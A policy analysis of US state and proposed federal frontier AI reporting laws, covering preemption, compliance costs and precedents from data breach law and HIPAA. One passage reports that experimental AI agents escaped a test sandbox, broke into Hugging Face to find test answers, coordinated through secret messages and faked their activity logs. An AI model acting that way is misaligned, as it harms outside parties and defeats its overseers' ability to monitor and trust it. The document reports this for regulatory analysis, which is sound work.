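The frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York cover the same subjects. Morrison Foerster calls them identical, but the laws' wording differs slightly. California's law, reproduced as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois uses California's wording but also requires the risk summaries in transparency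 reports to be machine-readable. One detailed framework, with one set of machine-readable summaries, should satisfy all three states.

Lawyers also tell their clients to proceed this way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to review what they have already prepared for California and New York, confirm that it is current, and build a reporting process fast enough to meet the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

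Even so, someone has to track the differences, and they are easy to get wrong. CSIS's comparison, which runs through June 2026, lists Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the act as passed sets it at 72 hours. A developer that made this mistake could face a $1 million penalty. Officials in the three states may also read identical wording differently. All three states require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a cautious company would report whenever any state's officials might expect it to.

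The laws may also diverge. Senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by July 2028. Another of his bills concerns third-party verification that developers follow their frameworks. If New York began to prescribe safeguards and Illinois prescribed different ones, a developer could be unable to comply with both. For example, one state might require auditors to keep copies of sensitive test results while the other prohibited copies from leaving the developer's premises.

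The alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* already calls New York's law "another unique state standard". That description fits the law's 72-hour deadline and rulemaking power, but it fits the rest less well. For now, the uniformity argument depends mostly on a forecast that states will diverge. New York's pending bills support that forecast, but so far state legislatures have copied California and dropped the most demanding proposals.

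### One theft under four laws

To see what the differences mean in practice, suppose the reporting duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act are in force alongside the three state laws, and the federal reporting channel is open. On day 0, a large developer finds good evidence that somebody has stolen a copy of its best model's weights. Nobody has been hurt.

Under the bill's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer must report the theft to the federal government by day 3. It does not have to report to the states, because they require a report only if a theft results in an injury. The developer therefore files one report whether the federal law is a ceiling or a floor.

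Now suppose that on day 20 the developer learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, and that the attack injured a patient. The state duties then apply, and their deadlines run from day 20.

| Law | Report due | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Day 3 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date; why the event qualifies; whether it involved internal use of a model; anything else required by regulation |
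| New York | Day 23 | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain statement of what happened; whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois | Day 23 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Same as New York |
| California | Day 35 | Office of Emergency Services | Same as New York |

If the attack still threatened lives, the 24-hour deadline in all four laws would also apply. Because the state laws accept any suitable authority with jurisdiction, a single call to the FBI might satisfy them all, but no court has ruled on this.

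Under a ceiling, the developer would file one report. The attorneys general of the three states could still receive a copy if they opted in, but the state agencies in the table would not get separate reports.

Under a floor, the number of reports a developer must send depends on what counts as a stricter state duty. If a duty to inform the state counts as an extra protection and so survives federal law, the developer sends five reports, with one to the federal government, one each to California and New York, and two to Illinois. If a court compared only the definitions, it might decide that the state rules on stolen weights are weaker than the federal rule because they require an injury, and that federal law displaces them. The developer would then send one report, as it would under a ceiling. If the states accepted the federal report as a substitute, which their laws allow, the developer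 would send two, because New York would still require a copy.

At most, then, a ceiling saves four filings per theft, and it saves none when nobody is hurt.

Extra filings also carry a security risk. Thieves who saw a report on stolen weights could learn how much the developer knows, and five recipients create more chances for a leak than one. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but officials can still pass the reports on. The Illinois General Assembly let the state's agencies send them to legislators, the governor and the federal government, and the New York State Senate version lets the office share them with other government bodies at its discretion. A developer can limit the risk by keeping its account brief, since the laws require only a short and plain statement.

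### The price of the difference

If each extra incident report takes 20 hours of work by lawyers and engineers at $1,000 an hour, four extra reports would cost $80,000, or 0.016% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. Twenty hours is a high estimate for a form with four short answers, most of which the company can copy from its federal report.

Federal government estimates suggest that $20,000 per report is high. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed rules requiring companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks. It expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, at a cost to industry of about $1.4 billion. That is less than $7,000 per report, even though the total includes the cost of reading the rules and preserving records.

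The timing may matter more than the money. Eighty hours is two weeks of one person's work, and the people doing it would also be trying to contain a theft. In the hospital example, though, the developer would have written its federal report 17 days before it had to tell any state.

Incident reports are a small part of what a ceiling would save. The table estimates the extra yearly cost to one large developer of following all three state laws as well as the federal duties. It assumes that every state duty survives under the floor and that ten large developers share the states' fees.

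| Extra work under a floor | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One incident a year; four extra reports at 20 hours each | $80,000 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Twelve extra reports at 5 hours each | $60,000 |
| Ownership filings | Three extra filings every two years at 20 hours each | $30,000 |
| Keeping up with state rules | One full-time lawyer | $400,000 |
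| State fees | New York and Illinois offices cost $3 million each, split among ten developers | $600,000 |
| Separate Illinois audit | One extra audit | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,170,000** |

These figures are assumptions, and the audit figure is the least certain. Based on them, the total cost is about 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.04% for one that earns $5 billion. All ten developers together would spend about $22 million a year. If every figure were five times too low, the cost would be 2.2% of revenue for the smaller company, a noticeable expense, and 0.2% for the larger one.

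Each large developer would pay more in state fees if fewer shared them. With only five, each would pay $1.2 million instead of $600,000. A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold would avoid most of the costs in the table.

The audit accounts for almost half of the total, and that expense may be avoidable. Illinois's audit covers transparency reports and other publications that the federal audit would not, but one firm could do both at once if federal and state officials accepted the result. If twenty states each required a separate audit, a developer would spend $20 million a year on audits, or 4% of revenue at the $500 million threshold. The case for uniform rules is therefore much stronger for audits than for incident reports.

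### What other reporting laws suggest

Companies have more than two decades of experience with differing state rules on data breaches. California's law, the first to require companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal information, took effect in 2003. By 2018 every state had such a law. The laws differ on what information counts as personal, when a company must inform the state and how long it has to notify residents. Colorado allows 30 days and Texas 60. Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a national one many times but has not passed a general law.

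IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2024), based on 604 organizations in 16 countries and regions, put the average cost of a breach at $4.88 million. Notification accounted for about $430,000, or 9%. That includes letters to the people affected, which a company would have to send even under a single national law, so the cost of differences between states must be lower. These figures are a rough guide, because the sample is international and IBM sells security services.

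A company with customers throughout the country may have to check around fifty state breach laws after one attack. If frontier AI laws multiplied in the same way, the work would require more than the one $400,000 lawyer in the table.

A ceiling on state law would not necessarily leave developers with only one form to file. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal rules in force on reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. It recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms so that companies under attack could spend less time on paperwork. The report supports the complaint about duplication, but the federal government created the duplication it describes. A publicly traded developer whose weights were stolen might also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the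 theft was material, and a ceiling on state law would not affect that duty.

Federal definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Developers under a new federal AI law could face similar uncertainty, although the FRONTIER Act would reduce it by defining a critical safety incident in the statute.

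Many of the same companies also report to the European Union. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSIS, the code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer whose weights were stolen would probably have to report to the EU by day 5, before anybody was hurt. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of incidents than any current state law. Congress cannot waive those rules, so a developer that sells in Europe needs staff who can investigate and report incidents quickly, whatever US law requires. Having those staff makes each additional American report cheaper.

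### Can one state set rules for producers elsewhere?

The Supreme Court has already heard the complaint about authority, in a case about pork sales. Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs were kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. California buys about 13% of the country's pork and produces almost none of it, so nearly all the cost of changing barns fell on farmers in other states. The National Pork Producers Council sued, arguing that farmers could not easily separate the meat bound for California and would have to change how they raised pigs for the whole country.

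Its argument relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state laws affecting interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court ruled against the producers. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the doctrine's main purpose is to stop states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, and that the producers had not claimed Proposition 12 did so.

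The justices divided over a looser test, which strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five voted, for differing reasons, to dismiss the producers' claim under this test. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let it continue in a lower court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with those four that the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but she voted to dismiss because she thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. A challenge to another state law might therefore still succeed if the burden were heavier or the law's benefits were easier to measure.

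Frontier developers would have a hard time doing so over reporting duties. The New York, California and Illinois laws apply to both in-state and out-of-state companies. The producers claimed that Proposition 12 would raise production costs by more than 9%, while the extra state duties in the table above would cost a developer less than 0.5% of its revenue. The states could also point to a local benefit, since the reports might warn them of danger to their residents.

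*Ross* is therefore an obstacle for the Justice Department's task force, whose mission, according to Jung, includes challenging AI laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". The task force's first success, in Colorado in April 2026, is weak evidence that it can overcome *Ross*, because the state's attorney general had agreed to pause enforcement before the court blocked the law.

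The comparison with pork also suggests that state laws on how AI models are designed would be the hardest to confine within a state's borders. A farmer can in principle keep some pigs in larger pens for California and sell the rest elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can send an extra report to New York without changing what it does for users in Ohio. It could not so easily build a "kill switch", like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, into a model for Californians alone. Because a design rule would affect users everywhere, the objection to letting the strictest state govern the whole country is much stronger for design rules than for reporting rules.

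Under *Ross*, that objection is for Congress to address. Gorsuch noted that Congress could use its constitutional power over interstate commerce to set national rules for the pork trade. It could do the same for AI reports without showing that the state laws are expensive.

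## What do states add when Washington does not act, and what can they not do?

If Congress replaces the state laws with a ceiling, states can no longer act when Congress fails to respond to a new development. Critics of preemption rely heavily on this point. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement reported by Roll Call that for two decades state lawmakers had "proven to be a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled.

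In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a preemption provision proposed for the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) summarizes their position that AI poses significant risks, especially to children, and that states need to be free to use existing laws and try new approaches.

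Every state passed a data breach law and Congress never passed a general one, which supports Carson. But states may not succeed in the same way with frontier AI reporting, because breaches are common and harm identifiable residents, while frontier AI reporting concerns rare events that may have no connection to any one state. There is now about three years of evidence on frontier AI itself.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023–2025

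The federal government acted before the states did, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defense.

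Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Every quarter, companies would have had to say whether they planned a training run above the threshold in the next six months. Those that did would have had 30 days to answer questions from Commerce. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

Commerce never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

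| Date | Washington | States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders reports on large training runs | |
| February 2024 | | California senator introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Commerce proposes quarterly reports | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Trump creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
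| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for preemption | New York enacts its rewritten RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Illinois enacts SB 315 |

The timing only partly supports the backstop argument. California's legislature took up SB 1047 while Biden's order was still in force, so it was not simply reacting to a federal retreat. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

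After the revocation, no government in the United States required reports on frontier models for almost a year, until California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Each later state law went beyond California's. New York added a shorter incident deadline, ownership filings, higher penalties for repeat violations and rulemaking power. Illinois adopted New York's additions except the rulemaking power, and added a yearly independent audit.

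The states did not replace everything the proposed federal rule would have collected. None of their laws requires a developer to tell the government about a planned training run. New York and Illinois will know which large companies are developing frontier models, and the regular summaries of risk from internal use may reveal a model before its release, but state officials could easily learn about a training run only after it had finished. However, the states require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, while the federal rule would have kept its reports confidential.

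The federal duty rested on an executive order, so a president could end it with a signature. A president could not repeal a statute that way, so the episode only partly shows how a federal reporting law would fare. But the FRONTIER Act would leave much of its detail to officials at Commerce, and an administration that lost interest could write weak rules or miss its deadlines while the statute remained in force.

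### What California has enforced so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 so far.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". California has not publicly acted on the complaint. Even so, outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published commitments, and SB 53 had made breaking those commitments a possible violation of law.

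A much harder case came in July, when OpenAI was running experimental models through an internal cybersecurity test. Its AI agents, which can take many steps toward a goal without supervision, exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack.

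Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes injury, which appears to have ruled out the hack on that ground. It also covers deception by a model, without requiring injury, and the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so another official might have seen the case differently. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether it did, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

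The injury condition came from bargaining. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that narrowed some incident categories to those "that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had grown weaker after the technology industry lobbied. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for loss of control, so it would have required OpenAI to report the hack within 72 hours, a stricter duty than California's on these facts.

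Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. His claim is plausible because the vetoed bill required annual audits and had other reporting triggers, but he was defending his own bill while running for Congress. Even if SB 1047 had covered the hack, it might not have prevented it, since a report sent after an attack can only help officials respond and warn others.

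California pursued OpenAI by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. Bonta wanted a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

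On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies". SB 53 prohibits something similar, but it covers only the commitments in a developer's published framework.

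According to the complaint, the investigation got OpenAI to admit to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Members of Congress had also demanded records from the company, with little success, according to Mission Local. Bonta's powers had limits too. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its response to the hack as "extensive and transparent" and said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

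States without frontier AI laws also acted. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an account from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August.

This is good evidence that states act when Congress does not, but weaker evidence against the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would leave generally applicable laws in place, and Bonta's suit relies on two of them, so it could probably have gone ahead under that ceiling. OpenAI might still argue that section 9 barred part of the remedy, such as a court order to hire outside auditors.

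The public will have little evidence of how SB 53 is working for some time. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the incidents it learns of, but CalMatters noted that the report will be anonymized, so it will not show which models were involved. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the committee she chairs that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

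### Could a ceiling freeze the rules of 2026?

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California for stricter rules a month after the Hugging Face hack became public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company now wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford them.

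Whatever OpenAI's motives, its request illustrates the argument that a federal ceiling would make AI rules harder to update. Lawmakers learn from incidents, but if a state cannot change its law, only Congress can act on what they learn. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Writing about the June draft, Bullock regards the three state laws as foundations for later ones. He expects that, as risks become harder to deny, states will pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. State laws have proved much easier to pass than federal ones. A broad ceiling could therefore lock in a 2026 framework that he considers good but ultimately inadequate, even if more capable models made stronger rules necessary. He worries that the arrangement could last indefinitely despite the June draft's three-year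 sunset, and the July bill has no sunset.

The legislative record supports his claim about speed. Three states enacted frontier AI laws in a little over nine months, and New York rewrote its law about three months after Hochul first signed it. Congress has considered a moratorium, a discussion draft and several bills since May 2025 but has enacted none. States can also be slow. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, was still urging California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

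Under a ceiling, federal rules could change without a new act of Congress, but only in some respects. The July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. The Under Secretary could also update the rules for independent verification organizations and require more information in incident reports. If OpenAI's idea of monitoring models during training proved sound, Commerce might be able to make developers address it in their frameworks.

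Other parts of the bill would be much harder to change. The definition of a critical safety incident and the 72-hour deadline are in the statute, so Commerce could not alter them. When Commerce reviews the computing threshold, it must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, but it may only raise the threshold. More efficient training would usually be a reason to lower it.

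Suppose that by 2029 a company can train a model as dangerous as the leading models of 2026 with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold. That model would not be a frontier model under the federal law, and a company that trained nothing larger would not have to file transparency or incident reports. Commerce could not extend the law to cover it, and section 9 would bar states from requiring those reports. If the federal law were a floor instead, California could lower its own threshold the following year.

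The case for letting states update the rules is therefore strongest for thresholds and definitions, where the July bill gives Commerce little or no room to tighten them. It is weaker for what a framework must contain, because a capable regulator might revise that faster than a legislature could. It also depends on states using their freedom to make the rules stricter, whereas California's bargaining over SB 53 made them less strict.

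### What states lack

Bullock also argues that states cannot do this work well enough on their own. AI could have very serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, most of the regulatory work would fall to the federal government, which has far more expertise and money than any state. It is also the only government that can realistically run complex national security projects. That capacity takes years to build, so he wants Congress to start now.

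Bullock cites a June 2026 episode as an example of federal action without that preparation. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but he criticizes the government for being caught by surprise and relying on powers not designed for frontier AI. States have no authority over exports, so they could not have issued such an order or provided a better procedure for it.

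Bullock's more specific argument is that the Commerce Department has decades of experience turning a few lines of statute into detailed regulations, while most state AI laws depend on their text alone. Illinois, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but there is little agreement yet about what a good frontier AI audit involves. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock predicts a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

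The FRONTIER Act addresses this with licenses. To verify the largest developers, an organization would have to send Commerce a plan for measuring risk and checking that developers fixed any problems. Commerce could license the organization only after finding that the plan was adequate and the organization was independent of the AI industry. If models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, Commerce would have to revoke its license, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. A verifier that approved everything would therefore risk losing its business. That risk would have to be the main deterrent against careless verification, since the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

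But this system would cover only very large developers. For other large developers' yearly compliance audits, the July bill requires no license and uses almost the same wording as Illinois, including "demonstrated competence". Bullock's criticism of Illinois would apply to those audits too.

The difference in capacity is also clear with frameworks. Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" document that describes its practices in brief and general terms. He thinks California cannot realistically demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. The legislature intended a flexible law, so a company that provides very little detail can still comply. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law's requirements as ones "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices".

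But that limit comes from California's statute, and other states may be able to go further. Bullock concedes that New York's new office could in theory use its rulemaking power to tighten the requirements, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as Commerce could. The office has only recently made its first full-time hire. Senator Gounardes's bill would give it until July 2028 to set minimum standards for frameworks, while the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days.

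The June draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would pay for technical staff that a state office probably could not match. But Bullock is not sure officials would use this capacity, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. He still thinks the legal powers are worth creating, because a later incident could give officials a reason to use them.

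Bullock's argument about capacity supports federal duties with or without a ceiling. Commerce could write rules and license verifiers while stricter state laws stayed in force. He opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far, although he said replacing only the states' catastrophic risk laws with strong federal equivalents would be a "very reasonable compromise". Supporters of a ceiling need another argument, such as the cost of duplicate audits or a shortage of qualified auditors if several governments required separate reviews.

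### States as enforcers of federal duties

Congress could stop states from writing their own rules and still let them enforce federal ones. The July bill sets out how state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

1. **Opting in.** A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to Commerce. A separate opt-in covers the verification organizations' reports and any violations they refer for enforcement.
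2. **Suing.** An attorney general who had opted in could ask a court for an order to comply and for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.
3. **Giving notice.** Before filing, the state would have to send written notice and a copy of its complaint to the US Attorney General and, for violations of the reporting duties, to the Under Secretary as well. If advance notice was not feasible, the state could send both on the day it filed.
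4. **Federal intervention.** The US Attorney General could then join the case, be heard on any matter in it, and appeal.
5. **Federal priority.** If the US Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violations while that case was pending. If the state had sued first, the court would have to pause the overlapping part of its case.

Suppose a large developer loses control of a model without anyone being hurt and reports it 20 days late. New York's attorney general, having opted in, sues the developer for the late report and for allegedly breaking its own framework. The late report alone could cost the developer up to $20 million. If the US Attorney General then files a separate suit over the late report, New York's claim about the report stops, but it can still pursue the framework claim. New York can resume the stopped claim if the federal case ends without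 a binding decision on the merits, for example because the government drops it. If it ends in a binding judgment for $500,000, New York probably cannot seek more for the same violation.

In some ways, states would have more to enforce than they do now. California could sue over an unreported loss of control that injured nobody, which it cannot do under SB 53. The maximum penalty would also grow every day. Alabama and Pennsylvania, which had to rely on letters and general investigative powers after the Hugging Face hack, would have specific duties to enforce for the first time. More officials would also be watching a few companies, which matters if the federal government loses interest.

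States could still enforce only the duties that Congress and Commerce had written, so weak federal rules would mean weak state enforcement. The express right to see a verifier's unredacted report belongs to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General. A state official who thought a developer had redacted too much could only ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

States may not be able to rely even on the opt-in. They would opt in under Commerce regulations, but the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. Without regulations, it is unclear how an attorney general could opt in, and one who had not opted in could not sue. In the section on reporting duties, the clause that gives federal suits priority also appears to cite the wrong paragraph, the one authorizing state suits. Congress could easily fix this, since the matching clause on verification cites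 the correct paragraph.

A federal settlement could also block a stronger state case. If the Justice Department filed its own suit and agreed to a small penalty in a binding judgment, the state would probably lose its claim for those violations. The bill gives states no right to object to such a settlement.

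## What did a federal floor do to health privacy law under HIPAA?

Congress chose a floor for medical privacy when it passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Doctors, hospitals and insurers must follow federal privacy rules and any state law that protects patients' information more strictly. Most of them have worked under these rules since 2003, long enough to see how states used their freedom to set stricter rules and what problems the differences caused.

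### A floor that came before the rules

Privacy took up little of the 1996 act, which dealt mainly with health insurance, fraud and the cost of medical paperwork. Section 264 told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to recommend privacy standards to Congress within 12 months. The *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996* (HHS, 1996) required the department to issue its own regulations within 42 months if Congress had not passed a privacy law within 36. Those regulations could not displace a contrary state law whose requirements were "more stringent".

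Congress therefore decided how the federal rules would treat state law before anyone knew what the rules would require. This was fairly safe with a floor, because stricter state laws would have kept protecting patients even if HHS had written weak rules. A ceiling, like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would have been riskier.

Congress then considered several privacy bills. In May 1999 O'Keefe (1999), speaking for state insurance regulators, told a congressional subcommittee that health privacy was one of the few areas where a federal minimum might be appropriate. Koyanagi (1999), speaking for a coalition of patient and disability groups, asked for a floor that would leave stronger state laws in place. Neither represented the hospitals that would have to compare federal and state rules. None of the bills passed by the August deadline, and HHS issued its regulations, the Privacy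 Rule, in December 2000.

### How the comparison works

HIPAA can preempt a state law only if that law is "contrary" to the federal rule. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, a state law is contrary if a provider would find it impossible to obey both laws, or if the state law is an obstacle to HIPAA's purposes. These two tests match the two kinds of conflict preemption.

HIPAA preempts a contrary state law unless an exception applies. The main exception covers state laws that relate to the privacy of identifiable health information and are more stringent than the Privacy Rule. A state provision counts as more stringent if it meets any one of six criteria.

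| Subject | What makes the state provision more stringent |
|---|---|
| Using or disclosing information | It prohibits or restricts something HIPAA would permit |
| Patients' access to their records, and their right to amend them | It gives patients greater rights |
| What patients learn about uses, disclosures, rights and remedies | It gives them more information |
| Patients' permission for a use or disclosure | It narrows the permission, adds protections or reduces pressure on the patient |
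| Record-keeping and accounting for disclosures | It requires more detail or a longer period |
| Anything else | It gives the patient greater privacy protection |

The list is necessary because a state law that lets a hospital disclose less than HIPAA does is stricter if it keeps information from outsiders but laxer if it keeps information from the patient. The regulation therefore excludes limits on disclosure to the patient from the first criterion. It also compares individual provisions, so a state can lose one section of its medical records law and keep the rest. Congress could borrow this method for AI reports, since the method does not depend on how many companies a law covers. The last row would be a poor model, though, because it leaves a court to decide what "greater" protection means.

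A state law that sets a shorter deadline can also count as more stringent. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state law that lets patients obtain copies of their records sooner than the Privacy Rule does. A provider that can obey both laws must do so.

Many strict state laws don't conflict with HIPAA, so they remain in force without its exception for more protective state laws. Suppose a state prohibits hospitals from disclosing a patient's HIV status in circumstances where HIPAA permits it. HHS's *My state law provides greater privacy protections on patients' HIV information* explains that the two laws do not conflict, because a hospital can obey both by not disclosing the information. Even if a court found a conflict, the state law would survive under the exception, because it restricts a disclosure that HIPAA permits.

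HIPAA overrode a Florida law that required more disclosure than HIPAA allowed. Since 1987 the state had required nursing homes to give a former resident's medical records to the resident's spouse, among others, on request. HIPAA lets a home treat someone as a dead resident's "personal representative" only if that person has legal authority to act for the resident or the estate. When several homes refused requests from spouses without that authority, HHS's civil rights office found that the homes had acted consistently with HIPAA, but Florida's health agency cited them for breaking state law.

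In *OPIS Management Resources LLC v. Secretary Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the nursing homes, holding that the Florida law was an obstacle to HIPAA's purpose of keeping health information confidential. The law let a spouse obtain a deceased resident's records "for any conceivable reason", whether or not the spouse had authority to act for the resident. Georgia had avoided this problem in 2006 by amending a similar law to require a HIPAA-compliant authorization with each request and to give a spouse authority only if there was no executor or administrator.

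The Privacy Rule also lets providers disclose information when another law requires it. That provision might have saved the Florida statute from preemption, but the state raised it too late for the court to consider. Mondaq's *Florida medical record disclosure law preempted by HIPAA*, a legal commentary, took the case as a sign that it may not always be simple to tell which law is stricter.

The ruling also came late, ten years after most providers had to start complying with the Privacy Rule. A Florida Senate study (2005) had set out HIPAA's preemption test eight years before the decision, but the legislature had not amended the nursing home law. HHS does not rule in advance on which law is stricter. In its guidance on HIV laws, it says that asking the department for an exception is "neither necessary nor appropriate" because a more stringent state law survives automatically. States therefore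 don't have to apply, but providers and their lawyers have to compare the laws themselves and may learn only in court that they got it wrong.

### Uniform billing and separate state reports

States have much less freedom over electronic billing. HIPAA required HHS to adopt standard formats for transactions such as insurance claims, payments, enrollment and eligibility checks. An insurer may not refuse or delay a doctor's claim because it is in the standard format.

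Section 1178 of the Social Security Act, which HIPAA added, displaces any contrary state law, including one that requires paper records instead of electronic ones (Social Security Administration, *Effect on State Law*). The exception for more stringent state laws applies only to privacy. If a state ordered insurers to reject every electronic claim that lacked ten extra pieces of information, an insurer could not obey that order and also accept the standard claim. Section 1178 would therefore displace the state law, even if the extra information were useful.

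A governor can ask HHS for an exception. HHS can grant one if, for example, it finds the state law is necessary to prevent fraud or to collect reports on health care delivery or costs. The federal standard stays in force while HHS decides.

Treating billing and privacy differently makes practical sense. HHS (2001) projected that standard formats would save $29.9 billion, more than the $17.6 billion it expected the Privacy Rule to cost. A billing format saves little if each state has its own version. But a hospital in one state can give HIV records extra protection without disrupting how hospitals elsewhere bill insurers.

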